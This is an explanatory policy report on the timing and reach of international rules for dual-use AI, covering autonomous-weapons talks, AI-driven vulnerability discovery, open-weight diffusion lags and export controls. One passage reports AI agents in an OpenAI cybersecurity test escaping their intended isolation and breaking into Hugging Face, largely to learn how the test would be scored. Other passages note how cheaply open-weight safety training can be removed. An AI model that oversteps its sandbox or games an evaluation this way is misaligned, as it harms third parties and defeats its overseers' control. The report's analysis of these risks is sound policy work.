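# When to make international rules for dual-use AI that spreads across borders

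## What is being regulated and why timing is hard

Dual-use artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can serve peaceful purposes as well as harmful or military ones. It crosses borders easily as files, online services, computer chips and engineers' know-how, so many governments and campaigners want international rules for it. They disagree about when to write them. Writing rules early means guessing what the technology will do, but if governments wait, the rules must displace the habits, investments and arsenals that have built up. Most of the diplomatic experience so far comes from autonomous weapons, which states have discussed in Geneva since 2014. The question of timing now also arises for general-purpose AI models that nobody designed as weapons.

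Software security is one example. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, that let an attacker crash any machine remotely. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times without catching it. The maintainers have since fixed both. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to eleven partner organisations and more than forty others that maintain critical software, so that defenders could fix flaws first. The totals come from Anthropic, which sells the model, but other defenders report similar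 gains. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in one month with the help of AI tools, according to BGR's *Google Discovers The First Known Case Of Hackers Using AI*.

Attackers also appeared to be using AI. On 11 May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that criminals had prepared a mass break-in using a flaw that an AI model had probably found and turned into a working attack. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular administration tool. Google and the vendor fixed it before the criminals could use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Observed Using AI to Develop Zero-Day for the First Time* reports that the code's textbook-style comments and invented severity score were signs of AI authorship. This evidence is circumstantial, but Google expressed high confidence in the conclusion. By 30 September,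 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) stated that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. In November, Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reported that Google had seen an AI framework exploit flaws on its own in real attacks.

### One capability, two uses

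A dual-use capability is something an AI system can do that serves both peaceful and harmful or military ends. Finding software flaws is one example. Defenders and attackers both have the model read code, spot a mistake and test whether an intruder could exploit it. The two uses differ at the last step, when the defender reports the mistake and the attacker keeps it secret.

A developer also cannot leave the dangerous part out. The overview page of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in security to its general skill with code, since a system that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find its weak points. Removing the ability to find weak points would damage the coding ability that customers pay for. A developer can instead put filters around the model. Anthropic blocks many security requests and relaxes the blocks for professionals it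 has vetted.

Lena Trabucco, of the Centre for Military Studies at the University of Copenhagen, contrasts AI with chemical agents, which states could identify and ban. She describes AI as a suite of technologies, many of them from civilian industry. The contrast is slightly too sharp, because some chemicals also have both civilian and military uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and it was used to kill soldiers in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles such cases by defining a weapon partly by the purpose for which someone holds the chemical. Inspectors can also measure how much chlorine a factory has and ask whether it exceeds what its stated business needs. They have no comparable quantity to measure for an AI model, because the same copy can be used to repair a bank's software or to attack it.

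*The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) describes AI as a general-purpose technology that extends far beyond a "widget", and cautions against treating military AI and autonomous weapons as the same thing. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some such weapons use no AI, and much military AI sorts documents or plans supply routes. Lawmakers can regulate a particular use, such as attacks on people without human approval, or they can regulate the general model or the chips that run it. A ban on one use leaves civilian AI alone but depends on knowing what soldiers do with their equipment. Controls on models or chips require less knowledge of the battlefield, but they also burden hospitals and software firms.

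### How capabilities spread

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other companies, states and private groups. It runs through several channels:

- **Open weights:** A developer publishes a model's trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy, run and alter the model.
- **Paid online access:** Customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, so the provider can refuse some requests and cut off some customers.
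- **Copying from outputs:** A rival collects a large number of a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them, without ever obtaining the original parameters.
- **Chips:** A company or state that acquires enough advanced processors can train a comparable model itself, or run one that others have published.
- **People:** Researchers change employers, move abroad and publish papers, and their know-how goes with them.

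The channels differ most in whether anyone can reverse the spread. A company can close a customer's account, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic predicted in April that abilities like those of its Mythos model would soon spread, possibly to actors not committed to using them safely. The criminals Google caught in May had used neither Mythos nor Google's own Gemini, so restrictions on those two models would not have stopped them.

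### Kinds of international rule

States can bind themselves loosely or tightly. Shared principles are among the loosest commitments, because they describe responsible conduct and leave each government to apply them. The parties to a weapons treaty adopted 11 such principles for autonomous weapons in 2019. A political declaration is a somewhat stronger commitment because governments endorse it publicly and by name, but it has no legal force. The United States launched one on military AI in February 2023, and Afina and Persi Paoli count over 50 endorsing states.

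Coordinated export controls come next. Several governments agree on a list of goods or knowledge that their companies may not sell abroad without a licence. The agreement may be informal, but the national laws that implement it penalise exporters who break them, so it often has more effect than its legal form suggests. A treaty is binding under international law, but only on the states that join it. The tightest arrangement is a treaty with inspections, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit the chemical plants of member states. Inspection is one form of verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement.

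Any new rule on weapons would add to existing international humanitarian law, which requires the parties to an armed conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, these duties already apply to autonomous weapons. States still lack specific prohibitions and limits. Humanitarian law also applies only in armed conflict, so it doesn't cover a gang that uses a model to break into a company's systems in peacetime.

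Talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. In March 2026, Reuters reported that 128 states were about to discuss whether they could reach consensus even on a non-binding text (Le Poidevin, 2026). Campaigners blame the procedure for years of stalemate, and in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), one of the organisation's deputy directors accuses some states of "weaponizing" it against progress. One advantage of consensus is that, because the United States, Russia and China are all parties, any text adopted has at least the acquiescence of the states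 that build the weapons.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argues that early on, when a technology can still be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify restricting its development. Once people can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

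The dilemma has two parts, an information problem and a power problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects show only after people have built it into products, deployed it at scale and made it part of economic and social life. On this view, some of the missing information does not exist yet, so more early research could not supply it. The power problem develops during the wait, as firms invest, armies train, and other systems come to depend on the technology, until a change that would once have been easy imposes losses on people who can resist it.

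Neil Renic, a researcher on war and emerging weapons, applied both halves of the timing problem to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He observed that campaigners often spoke about entrenchment but much less about what was still unknown. Some experts thought autonomous weapons were incompatible with the law and morality of war, while others expected them to spare civilians because they would attack more precisely and without human rage. States could not agree on how much autonomy made a weapon objectionable. A rule written amid so much doubt may fit badly if the technology develops unexpectedly, but waiting may let the first armies to benefit set off an arms race.

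General-purpose AI makes one part of the dilemma harder. Collingridge described control being lost as a technology became embedded in society. With an open-weight model, much of the control is lost on the day of publication, possibly before anyone knows what the model can do. A model offered as a paid service leaves more room for control, since its developer can monitor how people use it and change the terms.

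Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to favour decisions that people can later correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this answer. His advice concerned technologies, but it also suits rules, because they too can suffer from lock-in, where a poor rule or standard persists because changing it has become costly or politically hard.

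### Early, middle and late rules

Renic's terms for the timing of regulation are also useful here. The notice for a seminar he gave in January 2020, Oxford University's *Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2020), distinguishes regulation *ex ante*, before anyone has used a weapon or technique in battle; *in media res*, when it is new and in limited use; and *post facto*, after wide use over a sustained period. These timings correspond to stages of capability maturity, meaning how far a capability has progressed from prediction to everyday use.

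| Stage of maturity | What has happened | A rule made at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Experts expect the capability, but nobody has built it | Ex ante |
| Demonstration | Someone has shown that it works, but nobody has put it to practical use | Ex ante |
| First use | A few armies, companies or criminals use it | In media res |
| Widespread use | Many use it, and have done so for some time | Post facto |

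The boundaries between the categories in the table are not sharp. Some scholars use *ex ante* to include weapons that have been used in battle but not extensively, which moves part of the third row into the early category. People also disagree about which stage a given technology has reached. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by an international coalition of campaign groups, states that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. Anews is more cautious, because public information does not always establish how far a human took part in a particular attack. If the coalition is right, a treaty on these weapons would now come *in media res*, even if its supporters consider it early.

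A capability can also pass through the stages quickly. Google reported criminal use in May, 34 days after Anthropic's announcement in April, which shows how little time diplomats might have between a public demonstration and a first known misuse. The interval is a poor measure of diffusion, though, because the criminals had a different model and Google could show only that they had one flaw, while Anthropic claimed thousands.

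### When talks begin, when states adopt a rule, and when it binds

People who disagree about whether a rule came "early" often confuse the date talks began, the date states adopted a text, and the date the text became binding. A treaty usually becomes binding only after enough governments have ratified it. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to be bound by it, and then only for the states that have consented. States adopted the CCW protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, after almost a decade of efforts to secure a ban, and it entered into force in 1998.

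The gap is wider for autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings, which took place each year from 2014 to 2016, and the formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) followed. Judged by its start date, this is one of the earliest efforts on record to regulate a weapon, but it has not yet produced binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal force open. If they use the full two years and choose a binding protocol, it could hardly bind anyone before 2029. The world may therefore have started early on autonomous weapons and still be acting late.

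### Where the positions part

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots want binding law before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. Those who would rather wait argue that a law written before the technology exists is likely to fit it poorly and may forbid something that would have saved lives. Renic favours early rules but thinks the best time to make them is a "viability window", when a battle-ready weapon is expected soon but no one has used it. Others doubt that international rules are the right tool, either because they trust national laws and export controls to handle most of the problem or because they think no state could tell whether another was complying.

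Much of this disagreement depends on how fast capabilities spread. Governments have time to watch and learn if a rival or a criminal group needs ten years to match the leading developer, but if it needs only a few months, evidence of harm will tend to arrive too late to contain it.

A second dispute is over whether flawed rules can be fixed later. Supporters of early rules can accept a clumsy first draft if later conferences can improve it. But when changes require consensus, a state that benefits from a loophole can refuse to close it. Short-lived rules with a fixed review date would reduce the risk of locking in flaws, but states would have to renegotiate the whole agreement at each review.

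The hardest disagreement may be over verification. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike and a drone that does not can be the same aircraft with different software, and an inspector would not know what software its operators installed after the inspection. If this problem cannot be solved, a state that follows a rule requiring human approval has to trust its rivals to follow it too, no matter when they all signed it.

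## Whether national rules can keep up with capabilities that cross borders

A government can enforce its laws against people and companies that have staff, property or customers in its territory. With AI, the developer, the cloud provider, the user and the victim may each be in a different country. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concludes that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with harm that crosses borders and with firms that move to escape strict rules. It also lists costs of coordination and leaves open where coordination is needed.

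### Harm that lands in another country

A country that tightens its rules pays for the extra tests and delays, but much of the benefit goes to people abroad. Its government therefore has a reason to regulate less than people worldwide would want. Most governments also have limited control over imported AI models, because they can regulate the hospitals and banks that use them, but the people who decide how to train and test them work abroad. Bengio and colleagues report that American developers produced 64.5 per cent of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2 per cent.

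Few figures exist on how often harm crosses a border. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024. Only 322 of them, about 3 per cent, hit more than one member state. But the agency counted cyber incidents whether or not they involved AI, and the 322 would exclude an attack launched from abroad against a single country.

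An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be even to identify the developer responsible. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models for users around the world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later that the agents were probably its own and had come from a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents isolated.

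Both companies are American, so US law covered both the developer and the victim, and a US senator opened an inquiry. But it is unclear what the law requires. The main federal statute on computer break-ins punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended a break-in. Bengio and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in liability law, because victims may struggle to trace an AI-related harm to a design choice, and several companies may share responsibility. If the agents had broken into a company in Brazil, Brazilian police could have opened a case, but they would probably have needed American help to get the developer's records.

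### Developers and customers who go elsewhere

Regulatory arbitrage means moving a business, or part of it, to a place with looser rules. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from banking supervision, warns that uneven rules create regulatory havens. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how companies manage the identities of their AI systems, also expects arbitrage if countries don't coordinate their rules.

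So far there is better evidence that AI developers threaten to leave than that they do leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2023 news report that OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if the EU's rules were too strict, but OpenAI stayed. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that developers might have to relocate overseas, but its complaint was about energy supply rather than regulation. A leading laboratory that moved would have to relocate its staff and find new data centres, and it would still be subject to the laws of the countries where it sells.

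Other forms of arbitrage are cheaper. A company that cannot import restricted chips can rent time on the same chips in a third country. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia had been renting computing power to Chinese firms. Customers can also switch to a foreign supplier. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese models' share of its business traffic rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese trade-press summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, and many are probably looking for low prices, but the figures show how quickly buyers can leave developers covered by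 a national law.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a common baseline among the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction, and predicts that this would deter much of the regulatory arbitrage even without unanimous agreement. RedMonk finds that almost all of the largest and most capable open-weight models come from China, so a baseline with a different third member would leave out most of their developers.

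### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, websites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies. This stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy stored elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version.

Safeguards offer limited protection once a model's weights are published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection. Bengio and colleagues report that it can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Filtering suits biology better than software security, because dangerous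 software skills come from general coding ability, as Anthropic found with its Mythos model.

The release of Kimi K3 shows how little control a government has over a model released in another country. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American government testing institutes examined it in the meantime. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institutes also found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then published the weights. The institutes could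 warn defenders, but they had no authority over the release.

### How fast capabilities spread

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long a national restriction on closed models can keep a capability out of general circulation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated this lag in May 2026 using an index that combines many benchmark tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and counted the days since the leading model was last not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The gap on the index was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

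The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the scores. They counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these trials. A model can pass that test even if it is probably weaker than the older leader. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. Their previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

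Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for the May estimate, four months would become nearly eight. The post also cautions that some private tests run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

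In July 2026 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically educated novice to those for a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as the best models of February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, on which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's example has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

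AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests, and AISI could not tell whether a model had stalled for lack of cyber skill or for lack of long-range planning. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. However, the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the tests may slightly underestimate those models. The result also does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warns that these results do not support inferences about other capabilities, so a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber skills is no evidence about the lag in biological weapons or military targeting.

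Later figures do not show clearly whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is growing. Using Epoch AI's cyber index, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed models that led 6 to 7 months earlier. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

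| Source | What the lag measures | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, many benchmarks | May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months for the best open-weight model |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months for the best open-weight model |
| Barry | Cyber index | By November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
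| Raschka | Time to reach earlier leading scores | December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

These estimates use different tests and different models, so they don't show a trend over time. In all of them, the lag is months, at least in the areas measured. Legislation usually takes years, as Bengio and colleagues observe. But the lag only measures the time until a file becomes available, and someone still has to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and @IT describes running it on local machines as unrealistic. A small criminal group would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which a government may be able to regulate.

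### Relaxing rules for fear of rivals

Governments may also choose not to use the powers they have. Bengio and colleagues note that countries can face a trade-off between advancing their own AI industry and adopting safety measures that slow it, especially if they think other countries are not doing the same. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", which rests on the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

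Abiri's American evidence is mostly public argument. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". In 2025 President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban never took effect. In China, a 2023 draft would have required generative AI services to get a licence before launch. The final rules dropped the general licence but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content control. He concedes that Beijing's internal deliberations are closed to outsiders and that the evidence on its motives is circumstantial.

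Abiri thinks the sacrifice fails on its own terms, because it makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies a good deal, and the lead makes the country safer. He disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. But that figure is old. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware gave the best American model 65 points on a widely used index and the best Chinese one 47, though the index's method had recently changed. Short leads may also make a government more afraid of losing its lead during a brief pause, even though it gains less from racing.

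Despite fear of rivals, the European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws on advanced AI since 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe the laws' main requirements as transparency, risk management and incident reporting, which delay a developer less than a ban or a licence would. Governments probably face the most pressure to relax rules that would hold back a release.

### The case that a few countries can control enough

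Some people think national or allied controls can be sufficient because so few countries can build leading models. Some of the best figures supporting this view come from Gomes, who opposes access restrictions. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep rising at their recent rate. Controls on computing power or the largest training runs would therefore require only a handful of governments to agree.

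US export controls on AI chips are the main test of whether national rules can keep up. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration greatly expanded these controls with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted nearly every country into three groups. About 18 close allies faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were largely shut out, and most of the rest faced caps on the computing power they could buy. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight models.

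The Commerce Department withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so no one can say whether it would have slowed the spread of AI. The department argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries it relegated to second-tier status. The withdrawal shows a weakness of unilateral control, since a change of administration was enough to end a rule that covered most of the world. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* makes a similar point about American AI policy in general, in which one executive order soon gave way to a deregulatory replacement.

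Smugglers have evaded the older restrictions on China. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. He also cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, while chip restrictions were in force, and claimed could rival the leading American systems. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh go further, stating that such controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. They offer little evidence for this, and many contributors to their report work for Chinese companies and institutes that the controls affect.

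Nobody can observe how much progress China would have made without the controls, so their effect can't be measured directly, but there are signs of one. After the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting computing power, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if American companies also get better at stopping rivals from training models on their outputs. Raschka put the best Chinese model only about three months behind in December. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Chinese-made chips, which would make it less dependent on American ones.

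The evidence best supports the claim that chip controls can delay a rival and raise its costs, mostly for models that need very large training runs. They cannot prevent the use of models that already exist. They also give the United States no way to make a Chinese developer test its models or withhold the weights, and China has enough chips and engineers to keep publishing models.

### The reach of European law

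A jurisdiction with a large market can also influence foreign companies through its own laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Foreign companies obey EU rules because the market is too valuable to give up, and they often apply the same rules elsewhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Supporters of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, hope for the same result. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose a systemic risk and gives their developers additional duties.

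The effect should be strongest for duties that attach to the model as a whole. A developer that evaluates a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe has also evaluated the model it sells in Japan. It can limit other duties, such as showing an on-screen notice, to European users, and it can launch a product late in Europe or not at all. The 2025 Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, covers evaluations, risk assessment and security for the most advanced models. Duties of this kind should also affect models sold outside Europe. However, Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge in detail how the new legal requirements will affect risk.

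The threshold leaves gaps. Developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which adds nothing to the training total that the Act counts. Gomes adds that many small models fall below the threshold, and that someone who strips the safeguards from a published model uses too little computing power to take on a developer's duties. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Criminal groups have no European sales to protect, so the commercial incentive behind the Brussels effect does not apply to them.

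Politics may also limit the Act's reach abroad. *Who Governs the Machine?* lists that reach, along with the American and Chinese action plans, as an instrument of geopolitical competition. A government that sees the Act this way may protect its companies from it. Abiri describes American pressure on allies to favor deregulation, which could weaken the law in its home market.

### Using the lag to prepare

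Others think that governments should prepare for capabilities to spread because attempts to stop them will fail. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that once a leading developer reaches a capability, others can reproduce it at a falling cost, so keeping it from everyone would require ever more intrusive controls. She wants governments and companies to strengthen their defences in the interval before the capability becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer".

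Cost figures support her premise. The price of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to data that Gomes cites. AISI compared a closed model with DeepSeek's V4-Pro on cyber tasks that both solved every time, and found that each task cost $12.50 with the closed model and $0.28 with V4-Pro. AISI also describes the lag much as Toner does, as a period that defenders with access to the best closed models can use.

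What defenders can do in four to seven months depends on the threat. Anthropic released Mythos early to software maintainers to try to use such a window, and Mozilla's rapid repairs to Firefox suggest that a well-staffed organisation can do a lot in that time. A hospital with old equipment that no longer gets updates may need years. Biological threats call for different preparations, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio and colleagues find these efforts uneven and largely untested against AI.

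Adaptation also needs some international cooperation, even though it does not need a treaty to stop capabilities from spreading. The buffer helps only defenders who can use the new capability, and the developer decides who gets access. If a country's banks and power companies do not get access, its government may first encounter the capability when attackers have it.

### When restriction backfires

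Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models can make the world less safe. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so a published one is among their few ways to use advanced AI without sending their data to a foreign company. If governments cut off these models without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation, where oversight is weaker. He prefers publishing models widely and building checks into the chips that run them.

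Hugging Face's defence against the July attack lends his argument some support. @IT reports that safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the company's requests to closed American models for help, so it used an open-weight GLM model from China instead. Part of this problem may have a simpler remedy than open weights, though, because providers can approve trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic does for some security professionals.

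His other evidence is less direct. In one survey, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people get around workplace bans on convenient products, but it is weak evidence of whether would-be attackers could replace a model that was never published. He also notes, correctly, that harmful retraining works on closed models whose providers let customers adjust them, but those providers can watch for it and close the account. His argument is strongest for models whose abilities are already widespread, because a ban would burden ordinary users and leave attackers with the copies they have.

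In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, after accusing Chinese firms of improperly copying American ones. @IT reports that 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models by the end of that week. Such a ban would shift business back to American suppliers, but criminals would presumably ignore it.

### What international coordination costs

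Even where national rules leave a gap, the drawbacks of an international rule may outweigh its benefits. Bengio and colleagues note that common rules limit national sovereignty, reduce the number of different approaches that governments try, and leave less room to adapt the law to a country's economy, culture and institutions. They add that negotiations among states with different priorities can drag on.

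The loss of experimentation matters most while governments know little about what works. The European Union, South Korea and California now have different laws on advanced AI, and in a few years researchers may be able to compare their results. A single global rule adopted today would prevent that comparison and apply any mistake everywhere. But a company that must satisfy several incompatible laws spends money on paperwork that may not make its models safer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that heavy compliance costs favour the largest laboratories, which can afford them, and an international rule could have the same effect on a larger scale.

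How much sovereignty a country gives up depends on what the agreement covers. A shared format for reporting serious incidents would take little of it, but a common licence for new models would take much more, because it would let other governments influence what the country's own companies may release.

### Which capabilities each argument fits

National and allied controls suit capabilities that still need scarce resources. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and a model that stays on its developer's servers remains under the law of the country where the developer operates. The European approach works for the same developers as long as they want European customers. Neither requires a new treaty, but both work better when the United States and the European Union do not undermine each other.

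National controls lose much of their force once a comparable open-weight model appears, which has recently taken three to eight months for general ability and cyber skills. After that, preparation is more useful. International rules could still help if they led the main countries developing AI, including China, to test models for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes them.

National laws on laboratories and DNA suppliers can still help prevent biological attacks after a model's weights have spread. A model may supply instructions, but a user also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. @IT mentions the argument that these barriers are far higher than those facing someone who attacks software. However, buyers can get materials from the country with the weakest laws, so there is a fairly strong case for common standards among suppliers.

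National rules work least well for military AI. A state's restrictions on its own autonomous weapons do not bind its enemies, and a foreign market's laws put little pressure on a government that can build such weapons at home. Export controls can slow a weaker army that depends on imported chips, but they do not set limits between the United States and China that either country has accepted.

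## What states have agreed on military AI so far

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and other military uses of AI since 2023. They have adopted principles, declarations and resolutions, but no treaty specific to either subject. International humanitarian law still applies, and much of what they have agreed restates that law or commits them to more talks.

### From the first warnings to the 11 principles

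In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur (independent expert) on extrajudicial executions, warned the General Assembly about "lethal robotic technology" and recommended safety standards, reliability tests and better accountability. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. In 2013 Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, asked states to declare national moratoriums on lethal autonomous robots and called for a panel of experts to propose an international framework within a year.

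Blanchard and Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that these calls rested on predictions. Some weapons could already fire on their own. The Red Cross's example, reported by the French technology site Clubic, is missile defences on warships, which have worked this way for decades, far from civilians. Such weapons had caused little public concern, which Blanchard and Goussac think may explain why governments didn't share the campaigners' urgency.

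In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) approved expert meetings, which Brazil and France had suggested. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group decides by consensus, and states outside the convention and non-governmental organisations can attend its meetings.

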